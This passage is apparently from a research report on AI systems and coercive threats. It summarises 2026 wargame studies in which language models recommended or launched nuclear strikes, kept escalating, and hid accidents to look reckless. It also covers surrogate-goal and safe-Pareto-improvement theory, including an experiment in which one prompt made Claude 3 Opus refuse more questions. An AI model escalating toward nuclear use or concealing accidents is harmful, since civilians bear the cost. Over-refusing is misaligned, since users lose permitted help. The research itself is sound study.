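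A target may try to estimate p by simulating the threatener, as players in a program game can. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a single simulation will usually show no threat, and even a thousand runs would give only a probability. A state that followed such a model's advice would be making something like Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", perhaps unintentionally.

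The models' choices varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that these differences may partly reflect real policy, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible had less effect. It significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

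The fixed list of answers may also have distorted the results. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually in favor of combining options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy with force held in reserve.

### The language of the prompt

Another study from August 2026 tested whether a model's decision to use nuclear weapons depends on the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. Launching would destroy the other country and guarantee victory, and nobody could retaliate. The instructions didn't mention civilians or morality.

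This resembles the position of the indifferent threatener described earlier. In one version, the model's country was already winning easily, so it had no need to launch. Five of the nine models launched in most runs anyway, whatever the language. The others launched less often, and some were much more cautious in Japanese.

| Share of runs in which the model launched | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
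| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, evenly matched | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing badly | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, already winning | 53% | 13% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs, even though it was already winning. When told to reason in Japanese from the same prompt, it launched in 37 percent. Strangely, telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the original launch rate of 40 percent.

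When reasoning in Japanese, Claude Sonnet often mentioned the moral cost or the millions of people who would die. It did so less often in English, but nearly always held back when it did. Among the 30 English runs in which it was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 that included moral language and 11 of the 17 that didn't. Touchent doesn't claim that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasons and its decision together. A Claude model also translated the prompts, which may have affected the results, although Gemini showed the same pattern.

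If the effect is real, the weight an AI system gives to victims, w in the earlier formula, may depend on the language it is working in. Two governments using the same model in different languages could end up with very different threateners. A target that tested the model in one language could badly misjudge what it would do in another.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies.

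| Study | Measure | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it reached the tactical threshold | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | Games in which it reached the tactical threshold | 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Escalation answers that recommended nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Touchent | Runs in English that ended in a nuclear launch | 100% |

Part of the gap comes from whether the studies count nuclear use per turn or per game. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of its turns would have about a one-in-three chance of using them at least once in a 20-turn game. But that can't explain the whole difference. Under Touchent's rules, a launch was the surest way to win, and the model was told that its leaders expected to win, while Jensen and colleagues set no score to maximize.

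League and Dawson, researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the goals given to the players are the main cause of escalation. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the AI players could set their own goals and describe any move they liked. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the goals or the freedom to invent moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

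In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training texts. They argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats credible. A model trained on these texts could mistake the public posture for leaders' actual views.

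Differences in how companies train their models must also affect how the models play. All the models in Payne's study played under the same scoring rules and probably learned from many of the same books. Yet in the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic threat within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never fired a nuclear weapon. Payne suspects that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, made GPT-5.2 more reluctant to escalate until a deadline meant it would lose if it held back.

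None of the three studies from 2026 had a human group, so they don't support the comparison with people that headlines about bloodthirsty AI imply. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defense attachés played against an AI-run Russian team, but the organizers were testing whether the AI made a believable opponent. In the survey by Smetana and colleagues, many officials and politicians would have advised a nuclear strike on Iran. The survey's scenario is too different from Payne's game for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to assume that people would have been more restrained in that game.

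The newest models in these three studies were already available in March 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

### What brinkmanship theory would predict

The side willing to go further usually won in Payne's simulations, but this is weaker support for the theory of brinkmanship than it first appears, because the rules guaranteed much of the result by giving territory to whoever chose the more aggressive option. The rules also rewarded tactical nuclear use directly. A strategic threat gained much less territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon.

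The game also left out most of what makes brinkmanship frightening. In Powell's formula, a state's resolve, the highest risk of disaster it will accept, is (w + c) / (w + d), where w is the value of winning, c is the loss from backing down and d is the loss from disaster. If w and c are both 10 and d is 100, the state will accept a risk of up to 18 percent. If disaster is no worse than backing down, with d also 10, it will accept any risk. Payne's scoring was close to this second case. A player that launched a full-scale nuclear attack could still win, and every game had a winner, including those with a full-scale nuclear war. The models played recklessly and made no concessions, as the theory would predict under this scoring.

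The accidents were closer to real brinkmanship because they created a risk that neither side fully controlled. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Claude never reached full-scale war, but that may have been luck. Suppose it made one strategic threat in each of nine games, and each threat had a 10 percent chance of an accident, which was equally likely to escalate it by one, two or three steps. Full-scale war was two steps above a strategic threat, so the chance of reaching it in at least one game would have been about 46 percent.

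Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to reduce the danger during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but the models mostly kept escalating. None of them told its opponent that a move had been an accident, although the instructions invited them to consider doing so, and some planned to gain an advantage by looking reckless. Staying silent may have been sensible, since an opponent couldn't check such a claim, but it led the other side to treat every accident as a deliberate attack.

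A better test of the theory would penalize both players for disaster and vary the size of the penalty, d. Powell's formula predicts that players take fewer risks as d rises. If the models took the same risks whatever the penalty, their threats would be much more dangerous than those of the leaders the theory describes. Payne has published the game's code, so other researchers could run this experiment by changing the scoring.

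## Redirecting threats to harmless targets: the theory and a first experiment

The remedies discussed so far, such as refusing every threat or proving one's strength, aim to stop threateners from making threats or carrying them out. Another approach accepts that some threateners will follow through and tries to make the punishment harmless. Work on this approach is nearly all theoretical, but it deals directly with threats against AI systems, and one experiment has tried part of the approach on language models.

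### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose Alice wants money but wants even more to stay alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), imagines that Alice changes her own goals so that she dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob now threatens to make one instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. Baumann called Alice's new goal a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work in 2016.

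People can't easily choose what to dread, but developers might be able to choose for an AI system. In the strait, it would work like this:

1. The target's government puts an AI system in charge of the fleet.
2. It works out what the threatener would lose by inflicting the suffering, and makes the system care as much about the threatener burning that sum of its own money as about the suffering itself. If the system would keep the fleet in port 70 percent of the time to prevent the suffering, it does so 70 percent of the time to prevent the burning.
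3. It convinces the threatener that the system really has this goal.
4. The threatener threatens to burn its money, since this works just as well.
5. If the system sends the fleet anyway, the threatener burns the money and nobody suffers.

A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. The table uses the earlier example, in which a threatener demanded almost 12 (rounded here to 12) from a target equally likely to lose 4 or 12. Punishing the target reduced the threatener's own payoff by 1.

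| | Threatener's gain | Target's loss without a surrogate goal | Target's loss with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target would lose 12, so it concedes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Target would lose 4, so it refuses | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 8 | 6 |

The threatener does equally well in both cases, so it has no reason to resist the change. The target still hands over 12 half the time, and Baumann accepts that threateners could grow more powerful this way. He thinks preventing the worst outcomes would be a large gain in itself.

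### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. Such improvements are hard to agree on when nobody can predict how a dispute would otherwise end. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked how players who leave their decisions to delegates could improve the result without predicting what the delegates would do.

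Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game the delegates play under new instructions. Write Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) for the outcomes the delegates reach, and uᵢ for the value of an outcome to player i. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty,

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i.

The values are those of the original players, even if the new instructions tell the delegates to want something else.

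In the paper's main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each lets a delegate decide whether to demand it. By default the delegates raise armies, because a country without one would lose to a country that had one. Under the new instructions, delegates can't raise armies, so they can demand the desert only by sending their country's leader. They must also treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

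| | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries demand the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 (leaders clash) |
| Only the first country demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see −3 for each side in the top row of both columns, so they face the same choice as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never pick an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If so, the delegates make demands exactly as often as they would have, but any conflict that results is a harmless quarrel instead of a war.

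If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise this average to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds. Even a country that is sure its rival would back down can accept the new instructions, because it expects 2 either way. But each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one of them could keep its army and take everything. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other's code can hold both sides to any safe Pareto improvement, as long as each side expects at least its threat point by default.

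A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement in which only the target changes its delegate's instructions. Other versions use money. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of Chicken in which two players each lose 9 if neither swerves and share a total of 6 otherwise. They agree that if neither swerves, they will act as if one had and pay 24 to an outsider. Each still loses 9, through a payment instead of a collision, so each is as careful as before. If each refuses to swerve one time in six, both refuse one time in 36, so the right to receive the payment is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players can sell that right in advance and keep the proceeds.

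Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. It also tended to give the players more to disagree about, because they could choose among improvements that favored different sides. Random games don't show how often real disputes would allow such an improvement.

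### Whether both sides would accept a fallback

An arrangement that would benefit everyone can still fail if one side expects to do better by staying out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this problem for programs that can read each other. Each program has a default plan. If the two defaults would clash, the programs check whether they both accept some outcome that is better for both. If so, they switch to it; otherwise they follow their defaults.

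The paper proves two main results:

- Each player does at least as well, by its own estimate, with a program that can renegotiate as with one that can't.
- Each player also does at least as well by accepting a fallback that gives both sides no less than their worst efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no other would make one side better off without hurting the other.)

In the earlier game of Chicken over something worth 10, two sides that both committed to demanding 8 lost 25 each. Each side's worst efficient outcome was to give in and get 2. With the fallback, each would therefore get at least 2, no less than by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that renegotiation can't always guarantee more than this.

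The proofs assume that the programs can read each other exactly, that both sides submit them at the same time, and that everyone knows the payoffs. They also assume that an indifferent player chooses to renegotiate. The most questionable assumption is that each player is certain the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate or for offering the fallback.

The Chicken game shows that a fallback can leave both players worse off if they take it into account when they choose their demands. Without a fallback, each side commits to its demand 10 percent of the time and gets 4.7 on average. If a fallback raises each side's payoff from a clash from −25 to 2, committing is never worse than staying flexible and is usually better, so both sides commit every time and get 2 each.

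To avoid this, each side has to make the same demands as it would without the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. The first requires that an agent's demand not depend on whether its counterpart takes part. The second requires that the demand be the same as if the agent had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected no fallback, meets only the first. The Center's researchers haven't settled which version a counterpart would insist on. They also think the second program in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper needs revision because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

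Surrogate goals may handle this problem better if developers install them early. A system that already wants to avoid the burning of money has as much reason to be careful as one that faces real suffering. But if its principal sets the demands after protecting itself from the consequences, the principal may ask for too much. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve the change.

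### The 2026 experiment

Developers can't directly set how averse a language model is to money being burnt, so they have to produce the right behavior some other way. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that a model should ignore, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in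 to the threat to burn money with how often it had originally given in to the real threat.

The four methods were:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer burning threats as it would answer real ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether someone was threatening to burn their own money, had it rewrite any such threat as the corresponding real one, and then asked it to respond to the rewritten text.
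- The fourth method was the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The three steps took place in separate conversations, so when the model decided whether to give in, it saw only what looked like an ordinary threat. It might have been less likely to give in if it had been shown that the threat was harmless.

Fine-tuning matched the model's normal responses best, and the three-step procedure was a close second, with or without the extra training. The simple prompt did much worse. A surrogate goal should also leave other behavior unchanged, so the researchers tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. A model that took the goal too literally might, for instance, campaign against an artist who burned banknotes.

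| Method | Match with normal responses to threats | Approximate change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse | Just over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

These figures are for models that reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the simple prompt changed behavior by more than 10 points. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step procedure had little or no effect on such tests, since it leaves everything except burning threats unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the procedure for this reason.

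The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. It refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable results for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better.

The experiment also tested only the target, with no threatener choosing between the two kinds of threat. The results therefore show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a real one, but not that anyone would switch to making harmless threats. The researchers had to work to get the models to respond sensibly even to ordinary threats. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

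### Whether threateners would switch

A threatener that doesn't believe in the surrogate goal will threaten the real one. Baumann points out that the target is then no worse off, since it responds to real threats as it did before. Convincing the threatener is difficult because an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal now cares about it, and wants to keep it secret to avoid inviting threats against it. It is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it into an AI system from the start.

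Observers usually judge what someone values from how that person behaves. A person who avoids danger, for example, evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal has no effect until someone makes a threat, so before then there is nothing to observe. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) says that an agent can gain credibility by wasting resources on its surrogate goal. AI systems could avoid this waste if outsiders were able to inspect their goals directly, but nobody can yet do this reliably for large neural networks.

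Even a threatener that believes in the surrogate goal may prefer the original threat, because it may know something the threatened system doesn't about what it would lose by carrying out each threat. Suppose a concession is worth 6 to the threatener, it would lose 1 by burning money, and the system gives in to either threat half the time. The threat to burn money is then worth 2.5 on average. If the threatener would lose only 0.5 by inflicting the suffering, and the system doesn't know this, the threat of suffering is worth 2.75, so the threatener chooses it.

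The target can fix this by giving in to harmless threats a little more often. If it gives in 54 percent of the time, harmless threats are worth 2.78 to the threatener, which then switches to them. The target loses another 0.24 per threat in concessions, but if the suffering would be a loss of 50 to it, it avoids an average loss of 25. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this kind of uncertainty, including a threatener's private knowledge of how third parties would react. The target could instead give in less often to real threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that this could backfire if a threatener overlooked the surrogate goal.

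A threatener might also threaten the surrogate goal and the original one together to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing platinum spheres of any size and minding larger ones more, so that a threatener could increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead. Surrogate goals don't help against a threatener that wants the target to suffer out of hatred or sadism, because it would get no satisfaction from burning its own money.

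### Whether harmless threats would multiply

Threatening mass suffering can bring sanctions or war, while threatening to burn one's own money is legal and probably wouldn't provoke anyone. Suppose a threatener would lose 20 units from other states' punishment if it committed an atrocity, and would gain 6 if the target conceded. It gains on average only if the target gives in more than 77 percent of the time. If it instead threatens to burn money and would lose only 1 unit by doing so, it gains on average if the target gives in more than 14 percent of the time. Redirecting threats to burning money might therefore replace a small risk of catastrophe with constant extortion.

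The remedy is to choose a harmless event that costs the threatener as much as the real one, which here means burning 20. Baumann calls such a goal threatener-neutral and admits that it is hard to find, because costs differ between threateners and change over time. If the goal makes threats less profitable, threateners might punish the target for adopting it by harming what the target originally cared about.

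Threats are harder to redirect when they put pressure on several people at once. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a single threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob needs a separate harmless threat for each person and may go back to threatening Alice's life. Governments that care about the same victims would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, but each might be tempted to pick one that attracted fewer threats.

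### Threats with no clear equivalent

In the experiment, the model could only give in or refuse, but a real target has other options. A company threatened with negative advertising could prepare a positive campaign to counter it, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A state could evacuate a threatened population or ask an ally for protection. Such a threat might also draw in a third country that would ignore a threat to burn money.

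For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure whether other agents extract as much from the system with harmless threats as with real ones, instead of checking each response for an exact match. That would at least show whether the system's bargaining position had changed. The system would still have to distinguish threats from hard bargains.

### Whether nuclear states could do the same

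Baumann wonders whether people's fury at burning flags or holy books works like a surrogate goal, since the burning does little direct damage to a country or religion. He calls the comparison debatable and presumes nobody chose these reactions deliberately. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Native American warriors of the Plains won honor by touching an enemy and getting away. Both customs could replace killing with something less harmful, but only if the losing side accepted the result.

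Redirecting threats to harmless targets has no close counterpart in nuclear deterrence. A government would have to fear the burning of its enemy's gold as much as the loss of one of its own cities. It can't make its leaders or voters feel this way, and its enemy would expect a president to let the gold burn. The president would be like a model that identifies the threat as harmless. A nuclear strike can also destroy an enemy's forces, which burning gold can't do, so a state would still threaten strikes for that purpose. A threat to make hostages suffer would be easier to replace because carrying it out wouldn't destroy any forces.

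States could also settle a dispute by a simulated war. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two countries that assign a territory by lottery, with each country's odds matching its chance of winning a war. However, the loser would still have its army and could fight anyway. AI systems that could bind themselves to the result would not have this problem.

Disarmament is the closest that states come to a safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, include it among the promises whose violation others can detect by watching what the players do. In the desert example, both countries could agree not to raise armies, and inspectors could check. But without armies, a clash between leaders does little harm, so both countries would demand the desert and get a payoff of 1 each. A country that expected its rival to back down if both kept their armies would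 expect a payoff of 2, so it would refuse to disarm.

The new instructions in the desert example avoid this because the delegates fear a clash between leaders as much as a war, and the more determined country keeps its advantage. States have no human delegates like that. States might be able to build AI systems that behave this way, but they would have to let those systems give up real territory to stop a rival from burning its own money.
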